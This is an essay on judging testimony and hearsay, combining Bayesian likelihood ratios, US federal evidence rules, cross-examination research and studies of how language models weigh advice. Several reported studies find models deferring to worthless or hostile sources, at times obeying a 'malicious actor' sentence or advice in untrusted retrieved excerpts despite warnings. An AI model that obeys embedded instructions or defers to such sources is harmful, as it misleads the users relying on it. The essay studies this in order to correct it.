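Each of the four dangers changes one or both of the numbers. The table starts with the engineer above and shows what happens when one thing goes wrong at a time. The amounts are invented.

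| What goes wrong | P(says "it failed") if it did | P(says "it failed") if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the pump failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Wording: "failed" sometimes means failed an inspection | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Sincerity: the engineer sometimes blames the pump to protect a colleague | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Memory: the engineer sometimes forgets a brief failure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 |
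| Perception: the engineer often can't see the gauge | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.50 |

Any of the dangers could have affected either column. A false memory picked up from the news would raise the second number, and a reason to hide a failure would lower the first. But the likelihood ratio is more sensitive to the second number. Unclear wording halved the ratio by adding ten percentage points to the false reports, while halving it through poor perception took a forty-point drop in the true ones. When someone reports something unusual, it is normally more important to ask how often they would say it if it were false.

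That is also the number an assistant is least likely to know. If the engineer's rate of false reports could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3, the final probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.4. The formula doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it shows that the assistant would learn more from finding out how often this engineer wrongly blames pumps than how many failures the engineer has caught.

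### Sources that are usually wrong

A report with a likelihood ratio below one should lower belief in its claim. For example, an engineer might say "it failed" with probability 0.1 when the pump failed and 0.8 when it did not. The ratio is one eighth, so the report lowers the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.03. This engineer is as informative as the original one, as long as the assistant takes the statement to mean its opposite. The assistant should ignore a source only if the source is equally likely to say "it failed" whether or not the pump failed.

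Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, work this out for a game with two urns. One urn holds mostly red chips, and the other holds an equally large majority of blue ones. Someone draws a chip from an urn the model can't see and reports its colour, telling the truth with probability q. The report is as good as seeing the chip at q = 1, worthless at q = ½, and "equally informative but reversed" at q = 0.

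Values in between weaken the evidence more than one might expect. If the urns are 80% one colour, seeing a red chip favours the red urn by a likelihood ratio of 4. Hearing about a red chip from someone who tells the truth 80% of the time gives a ratio of only about 2.1, because the report may be wrong about the chip and the chip may be misleading about the urn. Similarly, an engineer's statement about a pump may not reflect what the engineer believes, and that belief may be wrong.

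One half is the worthless value only when there are two possibilities. Most experiments on models use multiple-choice questions with four options, where someone who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. Suppose an adviser names the right option with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If option C is right, the adviser names it with probability r. If C is wrong, the adviser names it with probability (1 − r)/3, because C is one of three wrong options that the adviser could have picked. So

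likelihood ratio for the named option = r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r).

At r = 25% the ratio is 0.75/0.75 = 1, and the advice should leave the model's probabilities unchanged. At 50% it is 3, so a source that is wrong half the time is still useful. At 5% it is about 0.16, and at 0% it is zero, which rules out the named option. For example, if a model gives the four options probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and an adviser who is never right names the first, the model should move to 0, 50, 33 and 17%.

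A source's accuracy rate is enough to determine how far its report should move belief only under certain conditions. One of them, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), is that the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Real advisers tend to make the same tempting mistakes as everyone else. Suppose an adviser is right a quarter of the time, and nearly all their errors fall on the most tempting wrong option. When they name an option that tempts nobody, that is good evidence for it. The paper also found that a source is especially likely to mislead a model when the source repeats an error the model was already inclined to make.

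### The dog, the professor and the predictor who is never right

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured how far advice moves three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Some prompts added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", and others credited the opinion to the user's friend or dog. The researchers chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was correct. They ran each question up to 500 times with and without the advice to measure the change in the model's probabilities as well as any change in its answer.

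They report the change as a shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio adds the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds, so a shift of zero means the advice had no effect, and a shift of 2.08 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 8, like the engineer's.

Gemma's average shift for the dog was 2.08, a likelihood ratio of about 8. This gives a dog's opinion about an exam question roughly the same weight as the word of an engineer who is eight times as likely to report a failure when there was one as when there wasn't. Qwen's shift for the dog was 2.40, and one piece of its reasoning included the line "Maybe the dog knows basic physics." The shifts for the professor were 3.42 for Gemma and 3.86 for Qwen, so both models gave the professor more weight than the dog, but they gave the dog far too much. A more charitable reading is that a user who mentions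 what the dog thinks is probably joking about an answer the user favours. That would justify some shift, though perhaps not a likelihood ratio of 8.

The models' updates had roughly the right form. Bayes' rule adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability, and the models' average shift was fairly constant for options that began between 10% and 90%. But the shift varied a lot from question to question, and when the dog was persuasive on a question, the friend usually was too.

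To compare the size of the shift with a known benchmark, Guo and colleagues replaced the dog with "an independent predictor". They told the models the predictor's accuracy and that it otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options, as in the formula above. They tested Qwen and Gemma at nine accuracy levels, on 200 questions each.

| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
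|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the option out | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Both models moved towards the suggested option at every level of stated accuracy. When the prompt described the predictor as never right, Gemma chose the predictor's option 73% of the time, up from 49% without the advice, and Qwen went from 49% to 79%. Between 5% and 95% stated accuracy, the correct shift in log-odds rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. At 95%, Qwen's shift was almost exactly right, while Gemma's was a small part of what it should have been. Gemma barely used the stated accuracy, so it gave bad sources too much weight and good ones too little.

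The models can also move away from an option. When the prompt included a professor's opinion that the answer was *not* C, the average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. A predictor with 0% accuracy who names C conveys the same information, but the model has to infer that the answer is not C.

Describing the source as hostile reduced the shift more than giving it a low score did. When the researchers attributed the advice to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift fell to about 0.44 in both models, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.5. That is much smaller than the dog's, but it still has the wrong sign, since someone who is trying to mislead has no obvious reason to name the right answer. Responses also varied a lot. In some of the reprinted reasoning, a model rejects the option because the actor is malicious, while in other cases it treats the sentence as an instruction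 and obeys.

The last test is the closest to retrieval. Guo and colleagues put the professor's or the dog's opinion inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer page. For Gemma, this increased the dog's shift from 1.91 with the bare sentence to 3.18 on the same questions, but it made little difference for Qwen. They then added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. The warning reduced every shift by between one and two units, but all stayed positive. Qwen's shift for the dog fell to 0.99, and Gemma's for the professor fell to about 2.06, which is still a likelihood ratio of nearly 8. The instructions to ignore a source in *The SMeL Test* fell short in the same way.

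The researchers suggest that the pattern may come from training that rewards a model for agreeing with hints. They trained a very small model on an artificial task with two sources, one informative and one uninformative, and rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow both, though it followed the uninformative one less. This shows that such training could produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma. Because the method needs hundreds of runs per question, the tested models have only two to four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

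### Larger models, and a number that some of them ignore

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested larger models in a cruder way. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, with no room for step-by-step reasoning. Then they asked again, adding a sentence that said a source had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option. In one set of prompts, they described the source as "correct N% of the time".

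| Model | Switched at 20% | Switched at 50% | Switched at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the number, Claude only when it was high, and the other two hardly at all. This Gemma behaved very differently from the smaller one in the dog study, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that size may not be the reason. Qwen3-32B is about as large as the bigger Gemma and did not respond to the number.

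Fewer switches in the table are not necessarily better. The models didn't know that the suggested option was wrong, and a source that is right 90% of the time is serious evidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its own answer and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other options. If a source with 90% accuracy and evenly spread errors names one of those other options, Bayes' rule makes the two answers equally likely. A model that was less sure should switch. The four models answered only 43 to 59% of the questions correctly without any hint, so they probably had good reason to be unsure about many of those they got right. Gemma's 58.6% may therefore be closer to the ideal than GPT-5.4's 9.6%. Ravikiran and Vohra make a similar point and say that their results don't establish that any model defers too much.

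Qwen's row is harder to defend, because switching should increase as the source gets better, whatever the right level is. The 25% benchmark doesn't apply to this study, because the number of options varied between questions. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 20% of the time is better than chance. The smallest percentages are also hard to interpret, because the study doesn't report how often a model switches to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence.

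Calling the source an expert moved the models more than most of the numbers did. Across all four models, they switched answers in 41.1% of cases when told "A subject expert chose option X," compared with 12.5% for "Most people who saw this question chose option X," with the same wrong option in both. Giving an expert more weight may be sensible on specialised exam questions, but the prompt offered no evidence of expertise beyond the claim itself.

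### A stated reliability is another claim

That raises an objection to both studies. "This source is right 90% of the time" is itself a statement by someone who can't be questioned. It could be a mistake or a boast, and it has all four testimonial dangers. A model that doesn't do what the number implies may just be discounting it.

The objection is right about what a model should do in general. A web page's claim that its author is 95% accurate does not justify a likelihood ratio of 57, the value the four-option formula would give. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark in the dog study holds only for a model that accepts the description of the predictor.

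But we can calculate how much disbelief would be needed. A model that is uncertain about an adviser's accuracy can put the probability-weighted average of the possible accuracies into the formula. If it gives the description "never right" a 50% chance of being true, and otherwise puts the adviser's accuracy at 70%, it should use 35%. It would then move slightly towards the advice, by about 0.5, so a small positive shift at 0% can be reasonable. To justify their actual average shifts, Gemma and Qwen would have had to assume that a predictor described as never right was right about 65 or 71% of the time. Doubt on that scale amounts to ignoring the description. It also can't explain why Qwen3-32B treated 20% and 90% alike, unless the model gives no weight to stated accuracies.

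Even an accurate reliability figure may be the wrong one for the claim. An engineer who is right about pumps nine times out of ten may be unreliable about sprinklers. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) draws on an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, to separate two failures that look alike from the outside. A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or it can judge correctly and then not use the judgment. The dog study mostly concerns failures to use a reliability figure that the prompt supplies. Outside experiments, that figure is usually missing, so the model has to estimate it.

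A model that declines to estimate a reporter's reliability can end up ignoring the report. In the urn game, the reporter told the truth 80% of the time, but Arnold and colleagues didn't tell the models so. They asked the models how reliable the reporter was, with or without a short description of that person. Models often refused to judge and put the reliability at one half, which gives the report no weight. They did this in 13% of sessions when the prompt didn't describe the reporter, in 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and in 77% when it described a Black one. When they did make a judgment, they trusted reporters described as Black slightly more. Warning the models that reports were sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the refusals. In the dog study, by contrast, models discounted too little even after a warning. A general instruction to be careful directs a model to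 discount reports but doesn't specify by how much, and models can discount too much or too little.

Judging reporters by their track records worked better. When Arnold and colleagues ran the game for twelve rounds and revealed after each one whether the report had been true, the gap in trust between reporters described as Black and as white fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations they tested. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) applies the same idea to models that consult other models. Its system estimates each adviser's reliability from answers it has been able to check, rather than from the adviser's description. The estimates fell as the researchers gave the advisers more misleading information, though they still didn't match the advisers' true accuracy.

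A model with a source's track record may still misjudge how much evidence is behind it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models information about a biased coin and measured how far new tosses changed their estimates. A list of 64 tosses and a one-line summary of the same tosses should count equally, but the list counted as much as 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. When a source gave only the coin's rate of heads, the result depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Under one phrasing no new evidence moved the estimate, and under another the source's statement counted as much as 54 tosses. Larger models did no better. The weights were nearly right, at 58 to 67, when a reasoning step first wrote the counts of heads and tails into the context. An assistant that has checked ten of an engineer's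 statements and found eight of them true should therefore write down "eight out of ten" rather than "80% reliable", because the next mistake should lower the estimate much more after ten statements than after a thousand.

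## Cross-examination, and what can replace it when the speaker is unavailable

Knowing that an engineer has been right eight times out of ten doesn't help an assistant tell whether the remark about the pump is one of the mistakes. In court, the opposing lawyer would try to find out through cross-examination, by questioning the engineer after the side that called them had finished. The assistant can't do this because nobody knows who the engineer is. It may be able to get some of the same information in other ways, but to do that it needs to know what cross-examination would have achieved.

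### Questions for the engineer

A lawyer can ask about each of the testimonial dangers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence suggested asking whether a witness's perception was "accurate and full", how far later events have affected the memory, and whether the witness used words in their ordinary sense. The questions for the engineer, which also cover sincerity, might be these.

| Danger | Questions | An answer that would weaken the report |
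|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where were you when the pump stopped? Did you see the pump, or only a gauge? | The engineer was in an office and heard about it from someone else |
| Memory | When did you first tell anyone? What had you read about the fire by then? | The engineer first mentioned it a week later, after the news articles |
| Wording | Which pump do you mean? What did it do when it "failed"? | It was the backup pump, and it failed an inspection in the spring |
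| Sincerity | Who was responsible for the valves that day? Do you know them well? | A close friend was, and investigators suspect an open valve |

In the previous section, the probability was 0.50 when the engineer was someone who sometimes says "failed" about an inspection. Out of a thousand fires, 320 such engineers say "it failed". Of these, 160 are right, 80 are mistaken, and 80 mean the inspection. If those last 80 would say so when asked what they meant, the question leaves 240 reports, of which 160 are right. The answer therefore either raises the probability to 0.67 or lowers it to almost zero. Three quarters of the engineers would give the answer that raises it, so the average is still 0.50, but the question separates the reports about an inspection from the more reliable ones.

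This calculation assumes that the witness answers honestly, which a liar won't do. When lawyers suspect a lie, they ask for details that a lying witness would have to invent, then compare the answers with each other and with the rest of the evidence.

The oath and the witness's demeanour are also meant to discourage or expose lies. A witness who lies under oath can be prosecuted for perjury, though the drafters of the federal rules, in notes printed by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, thought the oath "perhaps less effective than in an earlier time". Jurors can look for clues in the witness's face, voice and hesitations. The drafters also thought people might find it harder to lie in front of the person they are accusing. These safeguards are less useful against honest mistakes, since an engineer who misread a gauge would swear to the wrong reading and look sincere.

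Demeanour may not help much, even in spotting liars. *Question Type and Cross-Examination*, a thesis on child witnesses, reports that adults who watched children testify could tell truth from lies 49.4% of the time after ordinary questioning and 52.3% after cross-examination, both close to chance. A model that reads only text may therefore lose little by not seeing the speaker's face. But text can also mislead. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Context Learning* that a model judging an answer only by its content can prefer a confident but invented explanation to a short correct one.

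### Honest witnesses who change their answers

Wigmore called cross-examination "beyond doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The federal drafters quoted him but were more cautious, writing of a "belief, or perhaps hope" that it exposes faults in perception, memory and wording.

Psychologists have since tested that belief, mostly with children. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews the experiments. In one, researchers took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station and interviewed them six weeks later. Eight months after that, an interviewer used questions modelled on court transcripts to try to talk each child out of four yes-or-no answers, whether or not the answers were right. For example, the interviewer might say that the child had never tried on handcuffs and that someone had told the child to claim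 otherwise. Of the children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one. Their final accuracy was no better than chance, even among those who had begun with every answer right.

If children retract true and false answers equally often, a retraction has a likelihood ratio of one. A juror who saw one of these children back down should have learned nothing about whether the first answer was true, although the retraction would probably have looked decisive. Nine- and ten-year-olds did better, changing wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

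The children mostly still remembered what had happened. When a neutral adult asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, accuracy returned to its earlier level. In another experiment, some children just answered the first set of questions twice. Their accuracy also fell, but cross-examination reduced accuracy several times as much.

Zajac and colleagues also report on court transcripts in which children aged five to thirteen alleged sexual abuse. During cross-examination, 75% of the children changed at least one part of their testimony, and some retracted their allegations altogether. We can't tell from the transcripts how many of these changes were corrections. Adults can also change their answers under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of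 a staged theft, and a trainee barrister questioned them four weeks later. The barrister persuaded 73% of them to change at least one of four targeted answers, though the percentage is rough because the sample was so small.

Cross-examination sometimes works as Wigmore hoped. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* found that it was better than repeating the first interview at getting the truth from children who had initially lied because an adult had coached them. But it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations. Zajac and colleagues describe a small study in which experienced trial lawyers questioned children who had picked up false beliefs from earlier, suggestive interviews. Many of the children became accurate, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

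Good questioning can also fail to reveal an honest mistake. Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, doubts that cross-examination protects defendants from mistaken identification. A witness who sincerely picks out the wrong man has no lie to expose and may answer every question consistently. Yet this mistake comes from faulty observation or memory, the kind of error against which Morgan thought cross-examination was most valuable.

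Part of the trouble is that the lawyer is trying to win. Open questions, such as "What happened next?", get the most accurate answers from children, but Zajac and colleagues quote a legal handbook that calls them "disastrous" in cross-examination, because the witness might say something that hurts the lawyer's case. An assistant has no case to protect, so it can ask "What did you see?" instead of "You didn't really see the gauge, did you?" If a person drops a claim after a leading question like the second one, the assistant should not treat that as strong evidence that the claim was false.

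### When the witness can't come

Under federal Rule 804(a), which *Article VIII* prints in full, a declarant (the person who made the statement) is unavailable as a witness in five situations: a legal privilege excuses them from testifying, they refuse to testify despite a court order, they say they don't remember, they are dead or too ill, or the party offering the statement cannot get them to court by reasonable means. The third situation can apply to someone in the witness box, since they have to testify that they don't remember, and lawyers can question whether they have really forgotten.

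The drafters of this rule explained that courts prefer live testimony to hearsay, and hearsay of a certain quality to losing the evidence altogether. A party must make a reasonable effort to produce the witness before it can use the hearsay instead. For some exceptions, it must also try to get the testimony another way, such as by questioning the witness under oath before the trial. It can't rely on the witness's absence if it deliberately and wrongfully kept the witness away.

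An assistant can use the same order. If it can reach the engineer, or someone who can, it should try that before relying on the forum post. If it can't, it should still use the post, but give it less weight than the engineer's own account. The effort should be reasonable for the question, so someone who is idly curious about the fire doesn't need an investigation. An AI system should also avoid making its own sources unavailable. If its notes leave out the name of a poster who would have answered a message, the next model to read them will wrongly conclude that there is nobody to ask.

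Sometimes the opposing party has already had a chance to cross-examine the speaker. Suppose the operator testified at a hearing about the fire, the company's lawyers could ask questions, and the operator has since died. Rule 804(b)(1) lets another party use that testimony against the company in a later civil case if the company had a similar motive to challenge it at the hearing. The rule applies even if the company's lawyers asked nothing, because the drafters saw nothing unfair in holding a party to its own decision not to ask. In a criminal case, the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses also matters.

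The drafters conceded that former testimony might be the strongest hearsay, since it lacks only the jury's chance to watch the witness. They still required the witness to be unavailable, partly because they believed that watching a witness's demeanour gives the oath and cross-examination much of their meaning. That reason is weaker than it seemed if adults can't tell truthful children from lying ones by watching them.

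For a model, the equivalent of cross-examination is any record in which someone with a reason to find fault questioned the speaker. A transcript of hostile questions about the pump deserves more weight than a press release that makes the same claims. But the model should check what the questioner was trying to find out. A magazine interviewer who asked the operator about twenty years in the industry did not test the claim that the pump had stopped.

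### The end of the oath requirement

Now suppose the operator is alive and testifies that the pump was running normally. A lawyer produces a letter from the operator to a colleague, which says the pump had stopped. Until 1 December 2026, a federal jury could use the letter to decide whether to believe the operator, but not as proof that the pump had stopped, unless some other rule admitted it. This was because the operator had not written it under penalty of perjury at a trial, deposition or other formal proceeding. The amended Rule 801(d)(1)(A) drops that condition, so the letter can now count as proof as long as the lawyers can cross-examine the operator about it.

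The old condition came from a compromise in Congress. The original drafters had proposed roughly what is now the law, and the Senate supported them. The House of Representatives wanted to admit an earlier statement only if someone could have cross-examined the witness at the time. The version Congress passed in 1975 required the earlier statement to have been made under oath, but did not require cross-examination at the time. It therefore admitted what a witness had told a grand jury, where defence lawyers normally can't ask questions, but not what the same witness had written to a friend.

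A committee answered three arguments for the old condition in a note that the U.S. Supreme Court sent to Congress with the amendment. One argument was that sworn statements are more reliable. The committee agreed that they probably are, but replied that the witness is now in court, under oath, and open to questions about the earlier statement. Another was that courts may struggle to establish what someone said informally. The committee thought this no harder than proving any other unrecorded fact.

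The third argument is that a witness may deny having made the statement, which leaves little to cross-examine. The committee replied that the denial is effective cross-examination, because the party the statement hurts could hardly hope for a better answer. This reply is good if the concern is fairness to that party, but less convincing if the aim is to find out about the pump. An operator who denies writing the letter won't explain where the gauge was or how long the alarm had been sounding.

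The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) had also pointed out an inconsistency, since a witness's earlier identification of a person already counted as proof without an oath. Most people find it hard to use a statement to judge the witness but not the facts, and the committee wanted to spare jurors that instruction. Two members dissented in 2024, and the final vote in 2025 was eight to one. The amendment concerns only admissibility, so a jury can still decide that the letter proves very little.

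Under the amendment, the chance to test a statement matters more than how formally it was made, and an assistant should apply the same priority. A technician who answers follow-up questions in an online discussion may deserve more weight than a company that issues a signed and stamped declaration and then declines to comment. But the experiments with children show that the quality of the questions matters too.

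### Asking the user, and looking for what the claim predicts

The user is often the only witness an assistant can question. When a user writes "my landlord says the boiler is safe", the assistant can ask for the landlord's exact words, when the landlord said them, and whether anyone has inspected the boiler. It might learn that the landlord said it was "probably fine" without having looked. But the user can't tell it whether an inspector overlooked a leak, because the user wasn't at the inspection. Each question takes up the user's time, so the assistant should mainly ask those whose answers could change its advice. It should ask them neutrally, because people can be talked out of things they remember correctly.

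When there is nobody to ask, the assistant can search for the answers instead. If the pump stopped two hours before the fire, the temperature nearby probably rose, an alarm probably sounded, and somebody may have phoned the maintenance team. A lawyer would ask the engineer about these events, but the assistant may find evidence of them in the plant's records.

Suppose the engineer's statement has brought the odds of a failure to two to one. The temperature record would show an early rise with probability 0.9 if the pump had stopped, and 0.3 if it had not. A rise would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, raising the odds to six to one and the probability to about 0.86. No rise would have a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, lowering the probability to about 0.22. The record is worth checking because either result would change the probability a good deal.

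This works only if the record is independent of the engineer. If the engineer filled in the temperatures from memory after the fire, the record adds little. The assistant should also decide what it expects to find before it reads the record, since almost any record can seem to fit a story afterwards.

### One model questions another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, adapted cross-examination to language models. One model, the examinee, answers a factual question in the form of a claim. A second model, the examiner, generates questions for the examinee, with follow-ups for up to five rounds, and then classifies the claim as correct or incorrect. Neither model can look anything up. The method relies on the fact that wrong claims tend to conflict with the examinee's other answers.

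In one example, the examinee claims that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus but still calls Hera the goddess of marriage. The examiner rejects the claim. The questions cleared up a problem of wording as much as a false belief.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on four collections of factual questions, including PopQA. With the ChatGPT of 2023 in both roles, asking the model whether it was sure caught 18 to 36% of its wrong claims. Cross-examination, repeated with a majority vote, caught 76 to 84%. Of the claims it rejected, 82 to 87% were wrong. On PopQA, 46% of ChatGPT's claims were right before questioning, and the published rates imply that about 82% of those it did not reject were right. These models are very old now, and the questions had short, definite answers, so the percentages may not carry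 over to current systems or to claims about a fire.

Cross-examination may fail when a model questions itself or a closely related model, because the examiner may share the examinee's errors. If both have learned the same falsehood, the examinee will answer consistently and the examiner will find no contradiction, just as cross-examination can fail to expose the mistake of a sincere eyewitness who picks the wrong man.

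We can estimate how much shared errors weaken an examination. Suppose an examiner approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so that its approval has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose it shares half of the examinee's errors and approves those as readily as true claims. It then approves 50% of false claims, and the ratio falls to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If it shares all of them, its approval is worthless. When it shares half, the likelihood ratio of a rejection, in favour of the claim being false, falls only from 9 to 5. An assistant should therefore take it seriously when a similar model finds a contradiction, but give much less weight to its finding none.

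Cohen and colleagues' results also limit how common shared errors were in their test. On PopQA, false claims survived about 16% of the time and true ones about 85%. If shared errors survive as often as true claims, they made up at most 0.16/0.85, or about a fifth, of the false claims. That is fairly low for a model questioning itself. Perhaps many of its wrong answers were guesses, and it guessed differently when the examiner asked about the subject in another way. The share is probably higher for popular misconceptions, which a model may have learned from thousands of documents.

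Using a different model as the examiner may help, but giving it different evidence seems a safer remedy. An agent that has read the maintenance log is worth questioning about the pump. One that has read only the forum post can do little more than repeat it. (Whether a model's answers to such questions are testimony at all is a separate problem.)

### Checking the speaker's record

The law has a substitute for questioning an absent speaker. Under Rule 806 in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, once a court admits a hearsay statement, the other side may attack the speaker's credibility with any evidence it could have used if the speaker had testified. That includes contradictory statements made before or after the one at issue, even if the speaker never has a chance to explain them. An assistant can do something similar by reading a forum poster's other posts and checking how their earlier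 predictions or reports turned out.

Models don't necessarily use a speaker's track record when they have it. Zhou and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, maths and programming problems along with two other agents' answers. The models also saw five earlier problems with those agents' answers. One agent was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models with rewards for correct final answers, then swapped the agents, so that the one with the good record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should then have adopted the wrong answers. When the models could read the agents' reasoning, the swap changed their accuracy by at most 5.4 percentage points.

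Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had learned little from the record and were judging the current replies. Judging the replies is sometimes reasonable, because a model should accept a sound argument that it can check, even from a peer with a bad record. In this test, ignoring the record usually led to the right answer.

The models did much worse when both peers were wrong. Qwen solved 64.9% of the maths problems when the researchers trained and tested it without peers. The version trained with peers, but shown only their final answers, solved 5.4% when both were wrong. Seeing their reasoning raised this to 48.7%, still below the score without peers. Two wrong peers who agree are especially likely to mislead a model that has learned to look for its answer among the replies.

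To make the models use the record, Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. The model first read only the history and wrote an assessment of each peer. It then received the new problem and the peers' replies, with its assessment in place of the history. This order kept attractive answers from influencing the assessment. Without further training, the method raised Qwen's accuracy on programming problems with bare answers from 50.0% to 75.7%, and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%. But the task is easy when one peer is always right, because the model only has to identify that peer and copy its answer.

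*Σ-Mem* (2026) describes a system that stores a record of how competent each peer has been and how the peers relate to one another. A central model judges whether to trust each peer's current answer, and the system combines that judgment with the record. It updates the record from outside feedback about who was right, so that the central model's own opinion doesn't become part of it. The record could in principle also help with shared errors, if it shows that two peers tend to fail together.

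But choosing a better witness doesn't guarantee a better answer. Σ-Mem returns the chosen peer's answer directly, whereas *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) studied models that consult a peer and then revise their own answers. The peers differed mainly in what evidence they could see, as witnesses to a fire would. Past experience changed whom the agents consulted, but the researchers detected no gain in accuracy.

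## What the speaker stood to gain or lose

Someone with a good track record can still have a reason to lie on a particular occasion. In the pump case, the operator and the company's press office were both well placed to know what happened, but they contradict each other. The operator's admission could end the operator's career, whereas the press office's denial could only help the company. Courts take this difference seriously, and an assistant should too.

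### The operator and the press office

Rule 804(b)(3) in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* makes an exception for statements against interest. A court can admit a statement that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it, because it could cost them money or property, defeat their own legal claim, or expose them to a lawsuit or prosecution. The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the risk must have existed when they spoke. In *Williamson v. United States*, O'Connor (1994) explained for the Supreme Court that even people who aren't especially honest seldom say such things about themselves unless they believe them.

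Most operators who ignored an alarm would keep quiet about it. Suppose one would admit it to a colleague with probability 0.3, and an operator whose pump was running would make the same admission with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the admission raises the probability of a failure from 0.2 to 0.88. The 0.01 has to cover honest mistakes as well as lies. Fear of losing a job discourages an operator from inventing a failure, but it doesn't prevent confusion between one pump's alarm and another's. If such mix-ups raised the rate of false admissions to 0.04, the ratio would fall to 7.5 and the probability to 0.65.

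The press office would probably deny a failure whether or not the pump had failed. Suppose the probability of its saying that all the equipment was working is 0.98 if that was true and 0.90 if the pump had failed. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so the denial lowers the probability of a failure from 0.2 to 0.19. A statement that avoided the subject would have been more informative, with a ratio of 0.10/0.02 = 5, and would have raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.56.

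If neither speaker was responding to the other, the admission and the denial together give 0.87. An assistant that reported only "conflicting accounts" would hide that one account is much better evidence than the other.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) benchmarks language models against an economic model of how much an interested speaker can convey when they face no penalty for lying. The speaker knows a number, such as a score for the condition of the plant's equipment, that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants the listener to believe a figure that is higher by b. The listener knows all of this except the number itself. If b is zero, the speaker can report the exact number and the listener can believe it. At b = 0.01, the speaker can credibly convey at most seven different messages, and at b = 0.12 only two, meaning "below 0.26" and "above 0.26".

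The cut-off comes from the speaker's temptation to exaggerate. A listener who hears "below" settles on the middle of that range, 0.13, and one who hears "above" settles on 0.63. A speaker whose true number is 0.26 would like the listener to believe 0.38, which is halfway between them, so either message serves equally well. If the true number is lower, 0.13 is closer to what the speaker wants the listener to believe, so the speaker truthfully says "below". In general the cut-off is ½ − 2b, where b is how far above the true number the speaker wants the listener's belief to be. The cut-off reaches zero at b = 0.25, and beyond that no message conveys anything. A press office that always wants people to think the equipment was perfect is well past that point.

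### Harris's two stories

*Williamson* began when a deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris's rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. Harris told a federal drug agent that the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson, that Harris had got it from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, and that he was supposed to leave it in a dumpster. When the agent started to arrange a delivery under police watch, Harris admitted he had lied about the Cuban and the dumpster. He now said he was driving the drugs to Atlanta for Williamson, who had been travelling ahead in another car and had seen the police search the suitcases. Harris refused to testify, so the trial judge let the agent repeat Harris's statements, and the jury convicted Williamson.

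The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment upholding the conviction. It held that the exception covers only those individual remarks in a confession that damage the speaker. When Harris said he knew there was cocaine in the suitcases, he gave up his only plausible defence. Naming Williamson did him little harm and may have helped him, since people with small roles often get shorter sentences, especially if they help the police catch someone more important.

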